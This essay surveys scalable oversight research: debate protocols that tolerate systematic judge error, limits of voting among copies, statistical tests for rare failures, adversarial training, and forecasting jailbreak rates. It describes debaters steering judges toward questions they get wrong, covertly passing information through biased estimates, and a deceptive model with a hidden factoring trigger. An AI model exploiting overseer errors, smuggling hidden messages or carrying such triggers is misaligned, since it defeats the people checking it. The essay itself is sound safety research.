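Voting can therefore resist a deliberate attacker if each voter reads a different piece and the attacker controls only a few. Web pages from unrelated publishers may meet this condition. The note that says "Send passwords" does not, because one person wrote both words. A report that an AI system writes about its own work also fails, even if an overseer gives each page to a different copy, because the system being judged wrote every page.

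## Debate with a judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

When an AI system has written the whole report on its own work, a second system can look for flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. Each attacks the other's weakest-looking claim, so the dispute narrows to smaller and smaller points. A person then settles one small question, and that verdict decides which system wins.

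Debate breaks a question into smaller ones, much as a group of copies does, but the debaters follow only the branch they disagree about. Debate alone doesn't help with a judge who always gets certain small questions wrong. A debater that trains against such a judge for long enough may learn which questions those are.

Christiano's proposal for failures of this kind attracted little further work. A reader of his 2016 post later searched a forum, found one passing reference in three years, and asked why people rarely talked about security amplification or meta-execution any more. Someone replied that both sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy might not behave well itself. Research on the underlying problem continued, though, and people working on debate now call it systematic human error.

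### Asking again and asking something else

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the judge as a function H that takes a question x and returns a random answer, because the same person may reply differently on different occasions. The failure rate p(x) is the probability that H(x) is wrong.

As with voting among copies, asking the judge the same question repeatedly removes random errors but confirms any mistake the judge usually makes. The only way to avoid such a systematic error is to settle the dispute by asking different questions.

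*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a protocol from 2024 that handles noise in the judge's answers by repeating the question. One debater estimates how likely the judge is to say yes. If the other debater disputes the estimate, a verifier asks the judge the same question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the estimate. With the proof's sensitivity constant set to 1, this takes at least 19 million answers, so a model that imitates the judge would have to supply them. The proof also treats every answer as independent, even when the question is identical.

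### An allowance for errors in unknown places

Irving starts from a procedure that would give safe answers if the judge made no mistakes, or only random ones. He then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, one debater, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, challenges it. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may replace the judge's answer with any other. A random question from μ must fall in this set with probability at most ε. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the claim survives that many errors.

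This protects against the judge's mistakes because the questions the judge gets wrong are one of the sets Bob is allowed to choose. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can choose that set and correct the answers. Alice's argument then fails, as it would have before a perfect judge.

Suppose that safety reviews use 250 standard checks and judges meet all of them equally often, so that each has a weight of 0.4%. If ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite any two. Alice claims that a software update is safe to install. If her only support is that the update passed its tests, Bob overwrites that answer and wins. But if she can also point to a code review and a trial on spare machines, and any one of the three would establish the claim, Bob can overwrite only two of them, and the third still establishes it.

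The three lines of support have to be independent. If they all rely on the same log file being genuine, and that is one of the standard checks, Bob needs to overwrite only one answer.

The judge may also be wrong about some of the three checks before Bob does anything.

| Alice's claim | Checks the judge gets wrong | Checks that favour Alice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 3 | Alice |
| True | 1 | 2 | Bob |
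| False | 1 | 1 | Bob |
| False | 2 | 2 | Bob |

Alice never wins with a false claim, because the judge can be wrong on at most two checks and Bob can overwrite both. She can lose with a true claim, though, because in the worst case the judge's mistakes remove two checks and Bob removes two more. She therefore needs five independent checks to be certain of winning, and a win for Bob shows only that she had no argument robust enough.

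In practice, Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff, for each question, whether to reject the judge's answer. Cliff starts from the same saved state each time, which keeps the choices consistent. Developers can test whether Cliff rejects too many answers by using random questions from μ. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject at most about ten answers in a thousand.

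The difficulty is that Cliff must work out in advance which answers to dispute anywhere in the argument. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but did not see how, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

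The protocol's value depends on which distribution μ is. It could be the natural distribution of questions people ordinarily get, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that the two may be very different.

Suppose a judge is wrong on one ordinary question in a thousand. If a debater learns to end every argument on a question the judge gets wrong, the judge will be wrong in every debate. Even if training only makes such questions a hundred times as common, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore no evidence of safety. The debater doesn't need to intend this, because training rewards any argument that wins.

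Developers could instead measure errors against the induced distribution. Irving points out that they can always determine this distribution by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But they would still have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of these questions, which may be unlike any that people have answered before. Further training would also change the questions, so an old estimate of ε might no longer apply.

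This stronger assumption appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument needs human judges, or models of them, to reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a stricter condition for a person questioning a single model. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next, that limit must hold after every possible conversation, not just on average.

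Steering can matter even when the verdict is right. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, a debater can bias its estimates slightly without losing the debate, and so pass the judge information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Wei Dai, the critic of meta-execution, had raised the problem of unfamiliar questions with Irving shortly before. He worried that people asked something they had never considered would give confused answers, or would need a lot of time and philosophical thought. Irving hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the induced questions differ too much from ordinary ones, but conceded that such a system would not be competitive if the questions people needed answered were too unusual. Dai objected that in philosophy people can see that their theories fail on some questions but can't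 say exactly where they hold. Irving answered that physicists knew the energies and length scales at which they had tested Newtonian physics, and that its limits began to show long before they had a replacement. A system that declines questions beyond such limits would be less capable, but he thought there was a chance it would be capable enough. Dai replied that the state of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was far more confusing than that.

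### Choosing ε, and finding arguments that survive it

Dai also objected to the protocol itself. He asked how anyone could choose a value for ε when many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving suggested two approaches. When spending more gives better answers, developers could have a team of experts work at length on a sample of questions and count how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. This requires knowing μ, which he called hard, and it misses any mistake the experts share with the judge. The second approach, which he admitted "isn't amazing", is to increase ε until the system stops making progress on the work developers need, then reduce it a little. That finds the largest allowance for error that still permits useful work, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate. If useful work stops at an allowance of 2% and the judge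 is wrong on 5% of questions, Bob can't correct all the mistakes and a false claim may win.

Dai's other objection was that very few claims may have an argument that survives ε errors. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether any given program eventually stops, something no ordinary algorithm can do for every program. Alice makes a claim about whether a program T stops but can't prove it without the oracle, and μ gives every program equal weight. There are about a trillion programs 40 bits long, so with ε at 1% Bob could overwrite 11 billion answers. That is probably enough to cover T and every program whose behaviour is relevant to it. Alice would then lose even though the oracle is never wrong.

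Dai was not sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses the set after seeing the question under debate. Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε. In the version with Cliff, however, the question comes before the snapshot, so the set can depend on the question.

The objection looks serious for any specialised subject. In the update example, each check had a weight of 0.4% only because judges met it so often. Questions about one unusual AI system would be a tiny share of the questions people are usually asked, so Bob could overwrite all of them. Developers could restrict μ to questions about that system, which would give each one more weight. But they would then have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all questions on a subject few people understand.

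### How people go wrong

A single number may also be too simple to describe human error. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed. Some causes produce roughly random errors, while others, such as manipulation, produce errors in a predictable direction.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found predictable errors. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was to be correct, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. About half the participants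 also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to investigate.

Participants without the suggestions got 74% of questions right, and those with them got 73%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. On average, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. When they found nothing that contradicted the answer, they tended to take this as support for it. One participant reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

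The probability that participants gave to the right answer also varied more by question than by person. In a statistical model, the spread between questions was about three times the spread between participants. This is the pattern that input-specific failures produce, and adding more people of the same kind would probably not have corrected the answers to the worst questions.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of help, with non-experts. The suggestions were also mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In a preliminary experiment, participants who talked to a weaker model scored 69%. Those who also read a short argument for each side scored 73%, no better than the model's own 75%.

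Longer debates seem to help more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while judges who questioned a single adviser arguing for one answer were about 50% accurate. When groups of judges combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

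Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs that many judges shared, but individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time. They were judging whole debates rather than the small questions at the end of one, so this figure is not an estimate of ε. It does suggest that hearing both sides cannot replace narrowing a debate to questions that people can answer well.

AI judges gained less from debate. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical AI judges deliberate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. This is a bad sign for plans to use models in place of human judges.

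### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared errors also cause trouble for anyone combining the answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do safety research and developers use it to estimate whether the next system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goal.

Suppose ten papers conclude that the new system is not scheming, and each had a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion even if the system was scheming. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong about a scheming system would be about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and would then mislead all ten, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%.

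Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate is poorly suited to this problem because it breaks a claim into deductive steps, and existing protocols cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain conclusions that are correlated. They also expect training on human approval to leave uncorrected the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

Irving's protocol does not need errors to be independent. Bob can overwrite any number of related answers, as long as their total weight is at most ε. But a mistaken theory of how agents behave could affect far more than 1% of the questions in a safety assessment, and Bob could not correct them all.

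### Protocols that limit the effect of one wrong answer

Most theoretical work on debate has focused on other problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with dishonest arguments whose flaws are too hard for an honest opponent to find, and leaves systematic errors in human input for future work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol, which also makes some arguments less vulnerable to a mistaken judge.

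Alice divides a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and they debate that one next.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she listed as support. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry if he checks one paper from the list at random. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol doesn't allow Alice to rely on an argument like that.

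If an argument has five levels and Bob has a one in four chance of success at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 debates raise that chance to 99%. Checking everything would take 9.5 billion final questions if each claim had 99 sub-claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the judge and uses no other information about how the judge decides.

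But they assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. If the judge believes all of Alice's false statements, no amount of sampling will expose them. For this to happen in a one-level argument with a two-thirds majority, the judge must be wrong about at least a sixth of the papers. In a five-level argument, being wrong about one final question in 7,776 can be enough, because only a sixth of the sub-claims at each level have to be false. A rule against sensitive steps therefore protects short arguments from a mistaken judge much better than it protects long ones.

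In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. Everyone agrees in advance on a computation that consults the judge at many points. The AI system carries it out, uses cryptography to commit to a full list of the questions and answers, and proves that the result follows from them. The verifier then picks random entries from the list and asks the judge whether the answers are right. This works if the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. If ε is 1%, 200 checks have an 87% chance of catching a list in which more than 1% of the answers are false.

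Fixing the computation in advance also leaves the AI system much less freedom to steer towards strange questions. Only errors on questions used in the computation count, so irrelevant questions don't affect the error allowance as they do in Dai's analogy. If a result would still be correct with 2% of answers wrong, developers could allow 1% for the system's lies and 1% for the judge's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps against systematic errors only if the other wordings or people don't produce the same mistake. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough, and what to do about tasks that nobody knows how to write down as a computation.

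## Testing whether either kind of failure has become rarer

A developer who adds voting or meta-execution to an overseer needs a different test for each to find out whether it worked. Random failures will appear if the overseer answers enough ordinary questions, but an input-specific failure may appear only when someone searches for it.

### Counting trials without a failure

If an overseer fails with probability p on each trial, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The result is only an upper bound, so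 300 trials without a failure give a bound of about 1% even if the overseer really fails once in a billion trials.

To show that an overseer fails less than once in a billion trials, developers therefore need three billion trials without a failure. If one failure turns up, they need about 4.7 billion in total. Running three billion trials is feasible, since a thousand copies that each answered one question a second would finish in five weeks. Checking the answers is harder. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 25,000 working years. An automatic checker is faster, but if it misses nine failures in ten, the number of trials needed rises to 30 billion. A checker with the same weaknesses as the overseer may never report the failures that matter most.

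Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just meets this requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

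Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because each remaining fault is rarer and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the test record of a real program, assuming it handled one input a minute. They calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed.

Butler and Finelli give a longer version of the argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which allows an exception for slow systems. Suppose a test takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second in use, the expected wait is the same million years. If it receives one input a month, the wait is 16 days, because with so few inputs, each can have a much higher chance of failure for the same total risk.

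This could help with an overseer that makes few decisions. If it makes 100 major decisions a year, and developers accept a 1% chance of any failure in that year, it can fail at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. Showing this takes 30,000 trials without a failure. But the trials have to resemble the major decisions, and developers may not have 30,000 realistic cases with known answers.

### The temptation to multiply

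Nobody can test a whole system to one failure in a billion. Measuring the failure rates of its parts and multiplying them works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are independent, the chance that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the same measurements are compatible with any chance from zero to about 1%.

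A long test in which no two versions fail together does not justify the assumption either. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

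The million-move Towers of Hanoi run can be misread in the same way. The formula that Meyerson and colleagues used gives an error rate after voting of about one in a billion moves, but it assumes independent votes. A million correct moves show only that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a second run would have a 95% chance of containing a mistake. The researchers also found no joint failures in a test of 10,000 moves, but this shows only that the joint rate is below 3 in 10,000, a limit 300 times the rate expected if failures were independent.

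Developers who want to know how often a group fails therefore have to test the whole group. They can show with a modest experiment that its members don't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson did, but confirming independence at very low failure rates takes as long as testing the group directly.

### Making a rare failure common enough to count

Failure rates can sometimes be measured indirectly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they count each appearance of that answer as one thousandth. On the questions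 they tested, their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also showed why a single answer per question is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with 1.6% of 313 such requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

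Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after its safety training, reverse the change, and keep going in the same direction until the model fails often. They then measure how quickly the failure rate is changing at that point and extrapolate back to the original model.

The main example is a model trained to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. In 2,000 tries, the model usually made no insecure comparisons either before or after the training, so direct testing could not show whether the training had helped. Of 41 estimates of various failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to about one in 100,000. The worst estimate was about eight times too low.

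Weighting the answers, as Angell and colleagues do, was often more accurate, but in one case it gave a rate about 75 times too low. The altered model had failed in different ways from the original, so the sample contained none of the programs that made up the original's failures. Extrapolation gave a better estimate in that case. But it requires access to both versions of the model, and it only works for a failure that the training made rarer. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code from one small model.

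For failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which divides the path to failure into stages. Testers measure how often runs pass each stage, counting only runs that passed the one before, so they can multiply the results to get the probability of failure. If a failure requires passing nine stages, and one run in ten passes each, the probability is one in a billion, yet testers can measure every stage with a modest number of runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) similarly concentrate their sampling on half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods need some sign that a failure is approaching, so a failure that came without warning would be much harder to measure.

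Testers also have to define the failure in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no reliable way to quantify the risk of unexpected failures. The newer methods don't change this, because each counts a kind of failure that somebody has already described.

### How hard a search has to be

To measure how hard it is to find an attack, Christiano suggested starting with brute force. He estimated that a person who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random queries do. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random queries.

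He therefore thought it would be easy to check whether 100 million (10⁸) random queries contain an attack, and he would have been surprised to find one that worked on a careful overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. On his measure of complexity, these numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. He was not sure where between them attacks would start to appear.

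The scheme may need more security than the easier test can show. By the 3/n rule, 100 million clean queries put the total share of attacks below 3 in 100 million, or about 25 bits. A group relying on a billion indivisible questions would need 30 bits, which takes three billion clean queries to show. Ten people would need about 18 months to show this if deliberate searching is 1,000 times as effective as random queries, and 150 years if it is only ten times as effective.

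Even a test that finds no failures is weak evidence about how often a skilled adversary would succeed. Suppose 3 in 100 million random queries would work as attacks, and an adversary's knowledge of the overseer makes the adversary a million times as likely to choose one. The adversary would then succeed on about 3% of tries.

### An experiment that measured both

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested one model both on ordinary inputs and against people trying to make it fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), they trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. They then used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training it on them.

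Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. They worked by hand at first, and later used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers trained new classifiers on these passages and on automatic paraphrases of some of them.

| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
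| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The test on ordinary passages was too small to measure the failure rate precisely. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, so the failure rate could have changed considerably without anyone noticing. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure classifiers this reliable.

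The time needed to find a failure roughly doubled, to 26 minutes. This was a clear improvement, but attacks were still easy to find, and it would take about twelve more doublings to reach a working year. Most attacks on the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses were old rather than side effects of the training.

The doubling may also overstate the progress. The contractors tended to write borderline cases, while the researchers used the same tool to find more blatant ones. After publication, one researcher took about 40 minutes to get a sudden, violent death past the classifier. The team later judged that it had fallen well short of its aim, and suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. That would slow the contractors down without stopping anyone who wrote differently.

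### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A model in public use may receive billions of queries, far more than its developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small sample how bad the worst of a much larger number of queries will be. For each query in the sample, they measure p(x), the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. They use the ten highest values to estimate how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases.

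Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it will shrink by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query would then have a failure probability of 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, among 10,000 queries, about 2% among 100,000, and about 5% among a million. A sample in which no query has more than a 0.1% chance of failure can therefore still indicate a serious risk at scale.

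Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information out of Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by a very large factor.

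Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would make the model fail more than half the time, which is also the rate above which voting stops helping.

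Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives any harmful answer, instead of using the fixed sentence. They also found that rewording a question can greatly change the estimate, even when the rewording isn't designed as an attack. Phi-4, another open model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully, but the estimate for one of 25 rewordings was 19%. A low failure rate on one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

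They then used 30% of about 7,700 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the queries at random, so almost every query in the second group closely resembled one in the first. The second group was also little more than twice as large as the first. This is good evidence that the method works for similar queries, but weak evidence that it works for new subjects or much larger numbers of queries.

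Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the sample. They did not test adversaries who adapt to the model's replies, as a system in training adapts to its overseer's verdicts.

### Whether training against attacks ever finishes

Repeatedly finding attacks on a model and training on them may not eventually eliminate them all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says it is not clear that this process can "bottom out" in a robust model. The process may remove only the kind of attack that is easiest to discover.

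They give an example of a failure that no ordinary search would catch. A deceptive model could behave well until it receives the two prime factors of a very large number. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but testers who don't know them can't produce them. The chance of typing them at random is negligible, so Christiano's measure would rate this attack as extremely complex, even though whoever chose the two primes could use it immediately.

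Developers could skip the input and alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had received the factors, then train it to behave well in that state. They would have to limit which states they create, or they might make the model believe that its developers want the harmful action.

The DeepMind researchers also recommend checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it. When bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to behave badly in ways that the training signal misses. Redwood's result is open to this doubt because the contractors who measured the improvement used the same kind of attack that had supplied the training examples. A better test would use people whose attacks were never in the training data, and give them a different tool.

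| Failure | Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure of one copy | n ordinary questions with no failure | The average rate is below about 3/n | Whether the rate is the same on every question |
| Failure of a whole group | n questions to the group with no failure | The group's average rate is below about 3/n | Whether the much lower rate predicted from single copies is right |
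| Input-specific failure, queries from a known source | Measure p(x) on a sample and forecast the worst | The worst query is probably tolerable, to within about a factor of ten | Other sources, and adversaries who adapt |
| Input-specific failure, deliberate search | People or programs look for attacks | Searchers with similar skill and time will probably fail too | Cleverer searchers, and triggers that testers can't produce |
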